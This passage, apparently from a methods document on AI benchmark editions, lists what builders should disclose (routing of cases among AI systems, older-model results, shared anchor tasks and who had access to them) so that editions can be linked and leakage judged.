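| Which AI systems handled or attempted the cases, and when the routing changed | Choosing link models whose failures didn't shape the sample |
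| Results for several older models on the new edition | Linking it to earlier editions |
| Which tasks the editions share, and who has had access to them | Judging whether anchors may have leaked |

Builders who use public code often can't supply the first two items, but they can still publish results for each task and run older models on every new edition.

A company can usually count the cases its own AI system completed, and it can publish their share of all cases without revealing any customer's data. Readers can calculate the bounds from that share and a model's score on the residual cases.
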